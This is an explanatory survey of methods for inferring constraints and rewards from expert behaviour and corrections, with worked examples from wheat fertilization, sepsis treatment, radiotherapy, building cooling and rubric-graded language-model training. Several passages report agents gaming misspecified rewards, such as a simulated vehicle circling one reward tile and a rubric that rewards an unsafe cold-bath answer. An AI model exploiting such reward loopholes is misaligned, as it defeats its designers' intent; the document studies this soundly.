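*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. Rudolf Kalman posed an early version of the problem for control systems in 1964, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it into reinforcement learning in 2000. The main difficulty is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a widely used remedy, the *maximum entropy* model, which assumes that people usually but not always choose high-reward courses of action, and are otherwise as random as possible.

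Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as known and infers only the constraints. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most tasks involve doing one thing while avoiding others, and that the reward for doing the first is often easy to write down. In the wheat field, the reward would be yield − 2 × nitrogen. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that researchers fix the reward because different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour.

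### Finding the likeliest constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraints that make the expert's recorded behaviour most probable. Under the maximum entropy model, the probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = exp(R(τ) / s) / Z if τ breaks no constraint, and 0 if it does

R is the total reward, and s measures how noisy the expert's choices are, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Z is the sum of exp(R / s) over all permitted trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood of the whole record is the product of its trajectories' probabilities.

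Adding a constraint makes Z smaller because it permits fewer trajectories. This makes everything the expert did more probable, unless she ever broke the constraint, in which case the likelihood falls to zero. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out anything she did.

Suppose the grower has ten seasons of records, each with three, four or five passes, and each extra pass would have added 50 kg to the reward. With s at 50 kg, the model predicts:

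| Passes | Reward (kg) | Probability with no constraint | Probability with six passes forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,540 | 1% | 3% |
| 3 | 8,590 | 3% | 9% |
| 4 | 8,640 | 9% | 24% |
| 5 | 8,690 | 23% | 64% |
| 6 | 8,740 | 64% | 0 |

Without a constraint, we would expect her to make six passes in about two seasons out of three. Forbidding six passes makes each recorded season 2.75 times as probable, and all ten together about 25,000 times as probable. Also forbidding two passes raises the likelihood by only a factor of 1.4. Making only two passes earned a poor reward, so she avoided it without needing a rule.

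This second step shows a flaw in the method, because forbidding something the expert never did always raises the likelihood of what she did. The highest-scoring set of constraints therefore forbids everything she did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, starting with the one that removes the most probability, and stopping when the next would improve the fit by less than a set threshold.

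One test of the method used a simulated nine-by-nine grid and 100 demonstrations of a walk from one corner to another. The method recovered most of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the constraints the method selected were false.

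They also applied the method to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The reward, which favoured short distances, came from walks across the empty floor. The method detected an obstacle in the middle and marked enough of its squares as off-limits that a walker would be unlikely to enter the rest, but it also marked three empty squares.

### Alternating between policy and constraint

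A program cannot test every candidate constraint one by one when states and actions are continuous, as drug doses are. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network, ζ (zeta), that gives each combination of state and action a score between 0 for forbidden and 1 for permitted. The score of a trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of the scores of its steps. The network learns by maximizing

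average of [R(τ) / s + log ζ(τ)] over the expert's trajectories − log Σ exp(R(τ) / s) × ζ(τ)

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. This is the average log-likelihood from the previous method, with ζ in place of a yes-or-no constraint. The sum is too large to compute, so the program estimates its effect by repeating three steps:

1. Train a policy to earn the highest reward while the expected cost, 1 − ζ, stays under a very small threshold.
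2. Run the policy and record what it does.
3. Adjust ζ to raise the scores of the expert's trajectories and lower those of the policy's.

On the wheat field, ζ might start near 1 everywhere, so the first policy would make eleven passes. The grower never made that many, so ζ would fall for the later passes, and the next policy might make eight. This would continue until the policy stopped at five, as she does. An extra term keeps ζ close to 1 wherever possible, so that the network forbids no more than necessary.

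In one experiment, a simulated vehicle earned 3 points each time it drove onto a golden tile on a track. It drove back and forth over one tile until it was given constraints learned from expert demonstrations, after which it drove around the track as intended. In another experiment, two simulated robots could walk backwards more easily than forwards, but the experts never went far backwards. The learned constraints again produced expert-level performance.

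Anwar and colleagues then transferred the constraints learned from one robot to a different robot and to a damaged copy with two legs disabled. Both reached expert-level performance. With constraints from two simpler methods, the robots broke no limits but earned less reward than robots trained without constraints, apparently because those constraints were too restrictive. All the true limits were absolute, and the experts never broke them.

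The repeated constrained training makes the algorithm slow and hard to tune. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that this repeated training is often unnecessary. In constrained reinforcement learning, the Lagrange multiplier λ scales a known cost until the policy keeps to the limit. When the program also has to learn the cost, it can learn the scaled cost directly, as long as any multiple of a possible cost is also a possible cost. The problem then reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that the reward is known and the program learns how much to subtract from it.

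On simulated control tasks, this simpler approach matched or outperformed the earlier methods. It needed some practical adjustments, such as keeping the learned cost positive and pulling it towards zero wherever the expert had been. Hugessen and colleagues note that earlier researchers had compared their methods with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning without trying to optimize it for this purpose.

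However, a large enough gain could still outweigh a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward. To keep the limit in new conditions, an engineer would have to turn the learned penalty back into a constraint, such as a cap of five passes.

### Limits inferred from sepsis records

These methods mostly let a program try forbidden actions in a simulator, but hospitals cannot try such actions on patients. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) infers limits from records alone, using a public database of intensive care stays. It divides each sepsis patient's first 72 hours into four-hour steps, with 48 measurements per step. The actions are doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor.

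The records contained no examples labelled as unsafe, so the researchers generated some. They trained a model to predict treatments and their effects, then used it to generate courses of treatment with unrealistically high rewards, reasoning that a policy could reach such rewards only by breaking the doctors' limits. A second network learned a cost function that was low for the doctors' decisions and high for the generated ones. This network used each patient's history, because doctors often gave different doses to patients with the same current measurements.

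For vasopressor doses, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, the results were:

| | Doctors | Earlier policy without limits | Policy with hand-written limits | Policy with inferred limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% | 0% |
| Changes of more than 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest dose | above 0.9 | above 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.11 |

The hand-written limits applied only to vasopressor doses above 1 and to large volumes of fluid, yet the resulting policy gave almost no vasopressor. Fang and colleagues considered the doses under the inferred limits more appropriate. But they put the typical range at 0.1 to 0.2, and the policy with inferred limits never exceeded the bottom of that range, while doctors sometimes gave several times as much. Those doctors may have been treating patients in severe shock. Experts are unlikely to have been following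 a limit that they regularly exceeded.

The evidence on survival is also weak. The researchers drew equal numbers of patients who had lived and died, picked the half whose treatment was closest to the policy's advice, and counted the survivors. A random half would average 50% survivors. The policy with inferred limits scored 60.0%, but the same model without limits scored 58.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A policy that gives little vasopressor will also resemble the treatment of patients who needed little, and those patients were more likely to survive anyway. The policy ranked first among ten on one type of estimate from past records and last on the other.

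The inferred cost rose with mortality, which Fang and colleagues took as a sign that it reflected the quality of decisions. But the cost may also have partly measured how ill the patients were. They acknowledge that their method assumes the doctors' decisions were optimal, which is not always true.

### Learning from safe behaviour alone

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, also generate their own unsafe examples, but stay close to what the expert did. Their method first learns from safe demonstrations how actions change the situation. It then uses a standard condition for the best plan under a constraint:

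λ × c = 0

Here c is below zero if the expert is inside the limit and zero if she is at it, and λ measures how much the reward would improve if the limit were relaxed. At least one of them must be zero. If the grower stops at five passes and a sixth would gain nothing, λ can be zero and no limit is needed to explain her choice. If a sixth would gain 50 kg, λ is positive and she must be at a limit. The program also changes the demonstrations slightly in ways that would raise the reward, and treats the results as probably forbidden. In simulated robot tasks, this method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that worked from fixed records, and needed less data. The demonstrations came from solving the control problem mathematically, so they did not include the bad habits of a human expert.

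Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, criticize the practice of multiplying scores along a trajectory. Twenty steps that each score 0.95 multiply to only 0.36, so a reasonable plan can look unsafe as a whole. A large reward can also make a plan attractive even when the program is unsure about several steps. Their method values each step separately and discourages the program from valuing an unfamiliar step more highly than the closest step an expert demonstrated. This lets a policy that has strayed learn to return to familiar situations. But the method doesn't produce a set of constraints that an agronomist could check.

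Both methods use demonstrations of a single task with a single reward. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026), the experts share constraints but have different preferences. In a simulated grid, one type of expert preferred to walk on grass and another on rocks, and neither could enter water. The program received 20 unlabelled routes, sorted them into two groups and estimated each group's preferences. It then added a constraint if doing so made both groups' routes sufficiently more likely.

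On a five-by-five grid, Shah and colleagues' program identified constraints with an average squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a version of the maximum likelihood method and 0.36 for the alternating algorithm. Grouping the experts contributed little to this accuracy. The error was 0.0267 when the program treated everyone as one group and 0.0233 with two groups, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Even with two groups, about 13% of the squares it marked as forbidden were open, typically because no expert had a reason to go there. Shah and colleagues suggest applying the method to cancer treatment, where patients share limits on toxicity but differ in how they weigh survival against quality of life.

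### A limit or a preference?

In the ten seasons of wheat records, the strong evidence for a rule against a sixth pass depends on the assumption that passes cost nothing. If the grower also counts each pass as costing 45 kg, the figure that best fitted the agronomist's choices, an extra pass gains only 5 kg and the model predicts six passes in just 24% of seasons. Forbidding six passes then makes the record about 16 times as probable, compared with 25,000 times when passes cost nothing. With a somewhat higher cost per pass, a constraint would hardly be needed to explain her choices.

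Learning the reward from the same records does not solve this. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour, proves that if the reward can take any form, a reward that explains an expert's behaviour in one setting may lead to the wrong behaviour when the constraints change and actions have even slightly different effects. A reward inferred on clay might therefore lead to bad decisions on sand. Restricting the possible rewards, for example to weighted sums of a few features, can solve the problem, but somebody then has to choose the right features.

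### Habits, shortages and lawsuits

Even when the records clearly show a limit, they do not show the reason for it, so a limit that exists for some other reason can look like a safety limit. A grower may stop at four passes because her father did. A hospital may avoid a drug for months because the supplier has run out. A doctor may order a scan for every headache because she fears being sued, and a program that rewards health and low costs would infer that omitting the scan is forbidden.

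Sometimes the records contain a natural test of what causes a pattern. If growers with their own tractors make six passes and those who rely on a contractor stop at five, the soil is probably not the reason for stopping at five. If a hospital stops using a drug and starts again once deliveries resume, the gap was due to a shortage. This test works only if the cause varies and is recorded. A habit shared by every grower in a district would look like an agronomic constraint.

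Exceptions cause the opposite error. Under the maximum likelihood method, a single season with six passes would rule out the constraint, even if the grower made the sixth pass in an emergency and regretted it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. Hospital records will rarely meet that condition, since clinicians often break rules they have helped to write. Methods that infer soft constraints tolerate some breaches, but they make it harder to distinguish a broken limit from a weak preference.

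### What the record leaves out

Experts may also act on something nobody recorded. If a farmer keeps her tractor off a field because the soil feels soft, but the moisture reading is the same as on days when she drives, the program can't use that reading to explain her decision. It may find no limit, or attribute her decision to another difference, such as the day of the week. Fang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by including each patient's history, but the history does not include a nurse's impression that a patient looks worse. More records of the same kind would not help, because somebody has to identify the missing signal and start measuring it.

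Constraints that matter only in rare hazards are even harder to infer. Watching a grower through ten dry springs doesn't reveal what they would do in a flood. Avoiding an action is also evidence of a constraint only if the expert otherwise had a reason to take it, which is why Scobee and Sastry's program missed the diagonal move. Chou and colleagues analysed which part of a constraint can be learned from safe demonstrations, and their method guarantees only a subset of it.

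Inference from behaviour therefore works best for limits that experts always observe even though breaking them would increase the written reward. The grower would never think to mention that she doesn't drive over her wheat eleven times, but her records show it clearly because the extra passes would have increased that reward.

### More tasks and a few questions

One way to remove false constraints is to watch experts do different tasks. Constraints learned from one task tend to forbid everything the expert did not do in it. Demonstrations of other tasks cover more situations and show that many of those things are allowed. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The researchers tested the approach in simulations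 of robot control.

On the farm, records for potatoes or barley might include seasons with six or seven passes over the same soil. Those seasons would rule out a general ban on six passes, but not a ban specific to wheat. The program also needs information about which limits the tasks share. A limit on driving over wet ground probably applies to every crop, while a limit on nitrogen after flowering may not.

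The other remedy is to ask the expert. Scobee and Sastry's method ranks constraints by how much of the expert's behaviour they explain, so an engineer could show the grower the first few and ask about each. She might say that six passes are impossible because of the contractor, and that she has no rule against two but would expect a poor crop. From the first answer, the engineer would also learn when to lift the limit. Constraints inside a neural network are harder to discuss, but the engineer could show an expert pairs of cases that the network scores very differently. The expert's explanation may still be invented on the spot, as with the stockbroker who was shown a graph of his own judgements. A follow-up question about a specific case, such as a year with a second contractor available, would help test it.

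### Preferences in the state of the world

Sometimes there are no records of decisions, only their results. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, observes that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. An unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it. An undamaged carpet is little evidence of whether they mind anyone walking on it, because it would look the same either way.

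The algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past models what people might have done before the robot arrived and favours rewards that would probably have led to the present state. In small simulated environments, it learned to avoid unwanted side effects and could also infer tasks that people would want the robot to do.

Considering every possible past is feasible only in very simple worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained models to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably led to it. Their program could reproduce a particular skill of a simulated robot from a single state in which an expert had left the robot.

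A farm also contains many traces of this kind. A strip of grass along a stream shows that somebody chose not to plough it, although wheat there would have added to the yield. A planner that started from the existing field could leave the strip alone even if nobody had recorded that choice. But the field doesn't show whether the grass is there to keep fertilizer out of the water or only because the ground was too wet to plough in the year somebody laid out the field.

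## What do experts notice only when they correct a proposed plan?

If a planner proposed ploughing up the grass strip beside the stream, the farmer would object and would probably explain what the strip is for, without an interviewer having to think of the question. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, saw this with the managers of large buildings, who could easily tell whether a situation broke a limit but found it very hard to list every limit beforehand.

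Optimizers are also good at producing plans that experts will object to. An optimizer exploits whichever missing limits gain it the most reward, so its early proposals tend to expose the limits that would change the plan most. An interviewer could spend an hour on soil types without asking about the number of passes, but an expert who sees plan B will bring it up at once.

### The critique loop

In a *critique loop*, the expert's corrections change the objective:

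1. The optimizer proposes a plan.
2. The expert accepts it or objects.
3. The expert and the engineer look for the feature behind the objection.
4. The engineer changes the objective.
5. The optimizer searches again.
6. The engineer checks that the new objective still agrees with the expert's earlier judgements.

Three rounds on the wheat field might go like this:

| Proposed plan | Objection | Feature | Change to the objective |
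|---|---|---|---|
| 11 passes | "Nobody drives over a crop that often." | Number of passes | Subtract 45 kg per pass, allow at most 5 |
| 5 passes, one just after heavy rain | "The tractor would sink." | Soil moisture on the day | Forbid passes above a set moisture level |
| 4 passes, one with 120 kg of nitrogen | "The crop would fall over." | Largest single dose | Allow at most 80 kg per pass |

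The third step is easy to get wrong, because an objection to "too many trips" could be about the soil, the diesel or the contractor. The earlier question about frozen ground would help here too.

The last step matters because changing a weight affects every plan. Suppose the optimizer proposes a fifth pass that gains 65 kg before the penalty, and the agronomist objects. The engineer raises the penalty from 45 to 70 kg per pass, so this pass now loses 5 kg. But the agronomist had earlier accepted a fifth pass that gained 60 kg before the penalty, and that one now loses 10 kg. The contradiction suggests that her objection was not about the number of passes. Perhaps the new pass came after flowering, in which case the objective needs a feature for timing.

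### Ripple-down rules

Ripple-down rules, one of the early responses to the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, build this check into the method. They grew out of an expert system for thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, which had become hard to maintain. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) recounts that the system's developers noticed that the experts correcting it justified their conclusions instead of explaining how they had reached them. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* notes that these justifications varied with the context. The developers therefore stopped treating an expert's reason as a general law and applied it only to cases like the one that had prompted it.

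Richards illustrates the method with animals. Suppose the program has seen a frog and a leopard and has one rule for each. Then it meets a toad, which croaks and has black spots. The frog rule comes first, so the program concludes that the toad is a frog. The expert enters the right answer and picks a feature that distinguishes the toad from the frog, such as its short back legs. The rules are now:

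- If it croaks, it is a frog.
  - Except that if its back legs are short, it is a toad.
- Otherwise, if it has black spots, it is a leopard.

The program stores the toad with the new rule as its *cornerstone case*, as it did the frog with the first rule. When someone later corrects a rule, the program shows its cornerstone case, and the expert has to name a difference between that case and the new one, so the old case keeps its correct answer. The program never edits or deletes a rule, and an exception applies only to cases that satisfy the rule above it. In the wheat field, an expert could add an exception for frozen ground to a rule against driving on wet soil without changing the limits on nitrogen.

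A later version allows several conclusions for one case, so a new rule may have to exclude many stored cases. Experts usually write a precise enough rule after seeing two or three of them. They may also have to make the same correction twice. For example, if one rule identifies frogs by their croak and another by their diet of flies, a toad that croaks and eats flies needs an exception to both rules. Commercial versions can add the second exception automatically.

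The first system in routine use was PEIRS, which added comments to laboratory reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, it started with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000, all built by a trainee pathologist. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using it when a new information system could not exchange cases with it.

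Some of the developers then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, whose customers use more than 800 sets of rules to produce over 28 million patient reports a year. Pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days' training. In one set that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, they spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. The median time to add a rule is a minute or two, because the pathologist has already noticed what is wrong with the comment and only has to select the feature that shows it.

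The evidence on accuracy is weaker. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* gives no error rate for PEIRS. The closest figure for its successors is that laboratories issue over 80% of patient-specific reports without a human check, which shows how much they trust the rules but not how often the rules are right. Many of the figures also come from the company, in which Paul Compton, one of the method's originators, owns a small stake.

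IBM researchers compared several methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses, and the results give some reason to think that experts' corrections generalize well. Ripple-down rules and statistical learning did about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the training data. The rules did much better on addresses from all over India, probably because the people who wrote them understood what an address should look like.

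Most of these systems classify cases rather than search for plans. A pathologist can see within a minute that a comment is wrong, but a season's fertilizer plan takes longer to judge, and correcting one part can change the rest.

### Corrections to radiotherapy plans

Radiotherapy planning is closer to the wheat problem, because a computer searches for the plan. The physician prescribes a dose for the tumour and limits for nearby organs. For prostate cancer, a planner might then ask the software to find the beam settings that minimize

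w₁ × tumour underdose + w₂ × rectum overdose + w₃ × bladder overdose

where each w is a weight. The physician reviews a map of the resulting dose and graphs of how much of each organ receives how much radiation. If she objects that the rectum gets too much, the planner raises w₂ and runs the software again. The weights have no direct clinical meaning, so the planner can't calculate the right increase from her comment. Too large a change may leave part of the tumour undertreated and lead to another rejection. A difficult case can take many rounds.

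*Inverse optimization* works backwards from an accepted plan to the weights that would have produced it. Suppose that, near the accepted plan, reducing the rectum term by 1 unit would increase the tumour term by 3 units and leave the bladder term unchanged. If the plan is optimal, this small change must leave the total the same:

3 × w₁ − 1 × w₂ = 0

so w₂ is three times w₁. Similar comparisons give the other weights, and the planner can start from them for the next patient.

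Real plans are rarely exactly optimal under any set of weights, so when Timothy Chan and colleagues in Toronto applied the idea to prostate cancer in 2014, they looked for weights that brought the accepted plan closest to optimal. They found that a few objectives with such weights could generate clinically acceptable treatments.

Like other methods that infer preferences from behaviour, this one assumes the expert prefers the plan she accepted. But a physician may accept a plan that could still be improved because the patient is due to start treatment. The accepted plan also doesn't include her objections to earlier versions, such as a small area of very high dose. Physicians therefore still need to judge the new plans, ideally in a blinded comparison.

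### Cooling two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues, mostly from Google and DeepMind, ran critique loops with real operators and equipment. They used reinforcement learning to control the water-cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the program chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used.

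Before the trials, the researchers drew up a list of limits with the building managers and Trane, the company that supplied the control system. The managers had never had to state their limits so exactly. The program had 59 absolute limits on its settings and 24 limits on measurements such as water temperature, where the managers could tolerate small violations. One temperature limit was a nested formula with six other quantities.

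The researchers found it very hard to get the managers to assign a penalty to each violation, so they used filters. The program considered up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, predicted the effects of each, and removed any combination likely to push a measurement past its limit. It then usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, allowing for uncertainty.

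The problems that Luo and colleagues report from operation came mostly from limits that were too strict or that conflicted. Sometimes the filters left no permitted action, and the researchers had to work out with Trane which limits were incompatible. At other times, the old rule-based controller took a sensible action that the new program would also have taken if its limits had allowed it. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Trane and the researchers relaxed the limits that caused these problems. The managers had apparently stated simple versions of rules that they applied more flexibly in practice.

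Comparison with the old controller is good at revealing limits that are too strict, but is less likely to reveal missing ones. A limit can also depend on how it is measured. In one case, the managers allowed a water temperature of up to 45°F at the main supply sensor. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher, so the program learned to set that chiller to 47°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, since the main sensor still showed 45°F. But if the main sensor was the faulty one, the water was warmer than the managers had meant to allow.

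Each trial lasted three months. The two controllers alternated, usually daily, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The new controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, while keeping to the limits about as well as the old one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this as evidence from two field experiments, not from a broad and lasting rollout. The trials can't show how much the corrected limits contributed, because the researchers changed other parts of the system along the way.

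### When designers correct their own rewards

Engineers often adjust a reward in a similar loop, without a domain expert, until the behaviour looks right. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people do this for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. All had training or experience in reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to train a simulated animal on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The animal had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and could eat only when it was not thirsty. The goal was to keep it free of hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible.

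Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward made up of just four numbers. One of them chose these:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the rewards look reasonable, with the highest for the best state and the lowest for the worst. An animal that stays earns 0.3 points a step, or close to 60 over the game, whereas one that leaves for the food risks becoming thirsty on the way and losing 1 point a step.

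For 53% of the 30 final rewards, the policy that scored best was not always the best one for the task. Most of these failures depended on the layout. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested an easy layout might have seen nothing to correct.

Booth and colleagues traced many errors to how participants thought about rewards. In their spoken comments, 83% of participants rated how good each state was, but only 30% mentioned that an optimizer adds the ratings up over time. An agronomist who scored each week of a season separately could make the same mistake.

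Through trial and error, participants also fitted their rewards to particular algorithms. The researchers used three standard algorithms to retest every reward tried by the 22 participants who had tried several and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward did much better than the final one with at least one algorithm. For example, one participant replaced a reward that scored 138,092 with one that scored 1,031 under the same algorithm. In a separate computer experiment with 5,196 rewards, changing only how heavily the algorithm discounted future rewards almost completely reshuffled their ranking.

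The 68% comes from a small group and one simple game, and the retest did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings. A final reward could therefore count as overfitted even if it worked best in the set-up its designer had chosen. In a critique loop, an engineer who changes a weight until the agronomist stops objecting may have compensated for a quirk of the optimizer. The objections may then return if someone installs a better optimizer.

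### Language models that rewrite the reward

A language model can turn a comment into reward code, so the expert doesn't need an engineer for every correction. In *CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025), two robot arms had to lift a pot and keep it level. After the first revision of the reward, the arms still did not raise the pot to the required 5 cm. A model that could read images and graphs examined the training record and flagged the lifting reward as too weak relative to the balance reward. A second model raised the weight on lifting from 80 to 200, lowered the weight on balance from 2 to 1, and stopped squaring the height. With the new reward, the arms lifted the pot high enough.

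*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to styles of movement, which people recognize more easily than they can specify. A robot dog told to trot might earn a high reward for moving forward while dragging its hind legs. After each attempt, a model watches the video and describes what is wrong. The program stores every reward it has tried and the resulting behaviour, so it can return to an earlier version when a correction makes things worse.

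A video model rated how well behaviours matched the request on seven simulated tasks, and ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier method. People preferred ROOT's behaviours in 51% to 63% of comparisons, so its advantage was sometimes very small. When a simulated four-legged robot had to creep like a spider, an earlier method scored 54% on a measure based on foot contacts and ROOT scored 36%.

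*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes work with ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends recorded health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Its health workers can phone only some of the women who may drop out, and an optimizer helps choose whom they call. The existing reward gave equal weight to every woman who listened, but staff may want to prioritize a particular group.

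The researchers wrote 16 such priorities in plain English, along with a target reward for each. Google's Gemini Pro read the priority and a list of facts known about each woman, and wrote candidate rewards. The program trained a policy on each one in a simulation based on data from 7,668 mothers. Gemini then read a summary of which groups had benefited, chose the best candidate and used it to write new ones. On a scale where random calls score 0 and the target reward scores 1, the averages were:

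| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing reward | 0.57 |
| Gemini's rewards without revision | 0.87 |
| Gemini's rewards after revision | 0.93 |

A high score did not always mean that Gemini had interpreted the priority correctly. In one prompt, the researchers used "technically challenged" to mean women who used a husband's or family phone. In one example, Gemini first favoured women who could not read, used a husband's phone or took calls in the evening. After revision, it favoured those who used a husband's phone and had joined through certain organizations. The summaries could not correct this error because Gemini evaluated them using its own interpretation of the prompt.

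Revision did not always improve the weights either. When the priority was older mothers, the target gave an older listener 21 times the weight of any other. In the published example, Gemini's first reward gave her about 1.7 times the weight, and the revised one only 1.2 times.

ARMMAN's staff could have cleared up the first misunderstanding in a sentence, but none of them took part in the loop. Behari and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, and they recommend that health experts monitor the summaries. *Balancing Act* (2024) adds a separate component that chooses among model-written rewards when a prompt contains several priorities.

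Models wrote the criticism in all these systems. People compared ROOT's finished behaviours but did not guide the search, and they judged movement rather than a specialist's work. So the pathology laboratories are still the best evidence that working experts can keep correcting a system for years.

### Expert time and hidden flaws

Other critique loops take longer than the minute or two that a pathologist spends on a rule, because the optimizer usually has to retrain after a reward changes before the expert can see the result. In ROOT, each candidate took about 98 million simulated steps on some robot-dog tasks. Luo and colleagues also describe their work on the limits as time-consuming, even though they had experts from Trane throughout.

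A language model could stand in for the expert between corrections. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a grading model receives the expert's comments in its instructions, as examples or as a rubric (a list of written criteria), and then scores further answers. The researchers collect a few expert judgements along the way to check whether the expert's own scores have begun to fall. The experiments used another model as the expert, so they do not show how much of a specialist's time the method would save.

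Experts also can't correct flaws they never see. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues tried to make ripple-down rules warn users about unfamiliar cases. For each path through the rules, the program records the values it has seen for every attribute. If a new case has a value outside that range, the program asks an expert to check the conclusion. When the researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the warnings caught every error, though about 40% of cases triggered an unnecessary warning. In larger tests with simulated experts, the warnings caught many errors but not all.

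A fertilizer planner could use the same check. If the agronomist had approved only plans with three to five passes, a plan with eleven would trigger a warning. But the check tests each attribute separately, so it can miss a dangerous combination of ordinary values. A 70 kg dose and a forecast of heavy rain may each be familiar, but when they coincide, the rain could wash the nitrogen into the stream. An optimizer is more likely than a random search to find such combinations if they raise its reward, and the agronomist can object only if the plan she sees includes the forecast.

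## How do experts' grading criteria become rewards for language models?

A language model in training may write a million answers, far more than any expert could read. Experts can instead write a rubric in advance that lists what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. Another language model, the *grader*, checks each answer against the rubric, and the total score becomes the reward.

### From checklist to reward

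Suppose a parent asks, "My three-year-old has a temperature of 39°C. What should I do?" and a physician has written this invented rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care, such as trouble breathing | +5 |
| Recommends a fever medicine at a dose suited to the child's weight | +3 |
| Recommends plenty to drink | +2 |
| Recommends aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children | −5 |

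The grader decides whether each criterion applies, and a simple formula gives the reward:

reward = points for all criteria that apply / sum of the positive points

If the total is negative, the reward is zero. Three answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Content | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Warning signs, correct dose | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| B | Warning signs, correct dose, drinks, and a cold bath | 10/10 = 1.0 |
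| C | Correct dose, drinks, and aspirin as an alternative | 0/10 = 0 |

Answer B gets full marks, although doctors advise against cold baths for a fever because they make the child shiver. The physician thought this was too obvious to write down, as the agronomist did with the limit on passes.

Most of the experiments below train the model with *group relative policy optimization*. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program makes each answer more or less likely according to

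(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

For the three answers above, this gives +0.46 for A, +0.93 for B and −1.39 for C. Training therefore discourages aspirin, but it encourages the answer with the cold bath twice as strongly as the one without.

If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. This is one reason to use several criteria instead of a single pass-or-fail mark. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a model passes a hard question 10% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will get the same mark 43% of the time, nearly always because they all fail.

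### HealthBench and its successors

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test how well models handle health questions. TechRound reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on it. It has 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a question for the model, and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. A criterion can add or subtract up to 10 points. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes its seven themes, five aspects of quality and "Hard" subset of 1,000 conversations. Most criteria apply to one conversation, but physicians also agreed on 34 for recurring situations. One of these is whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

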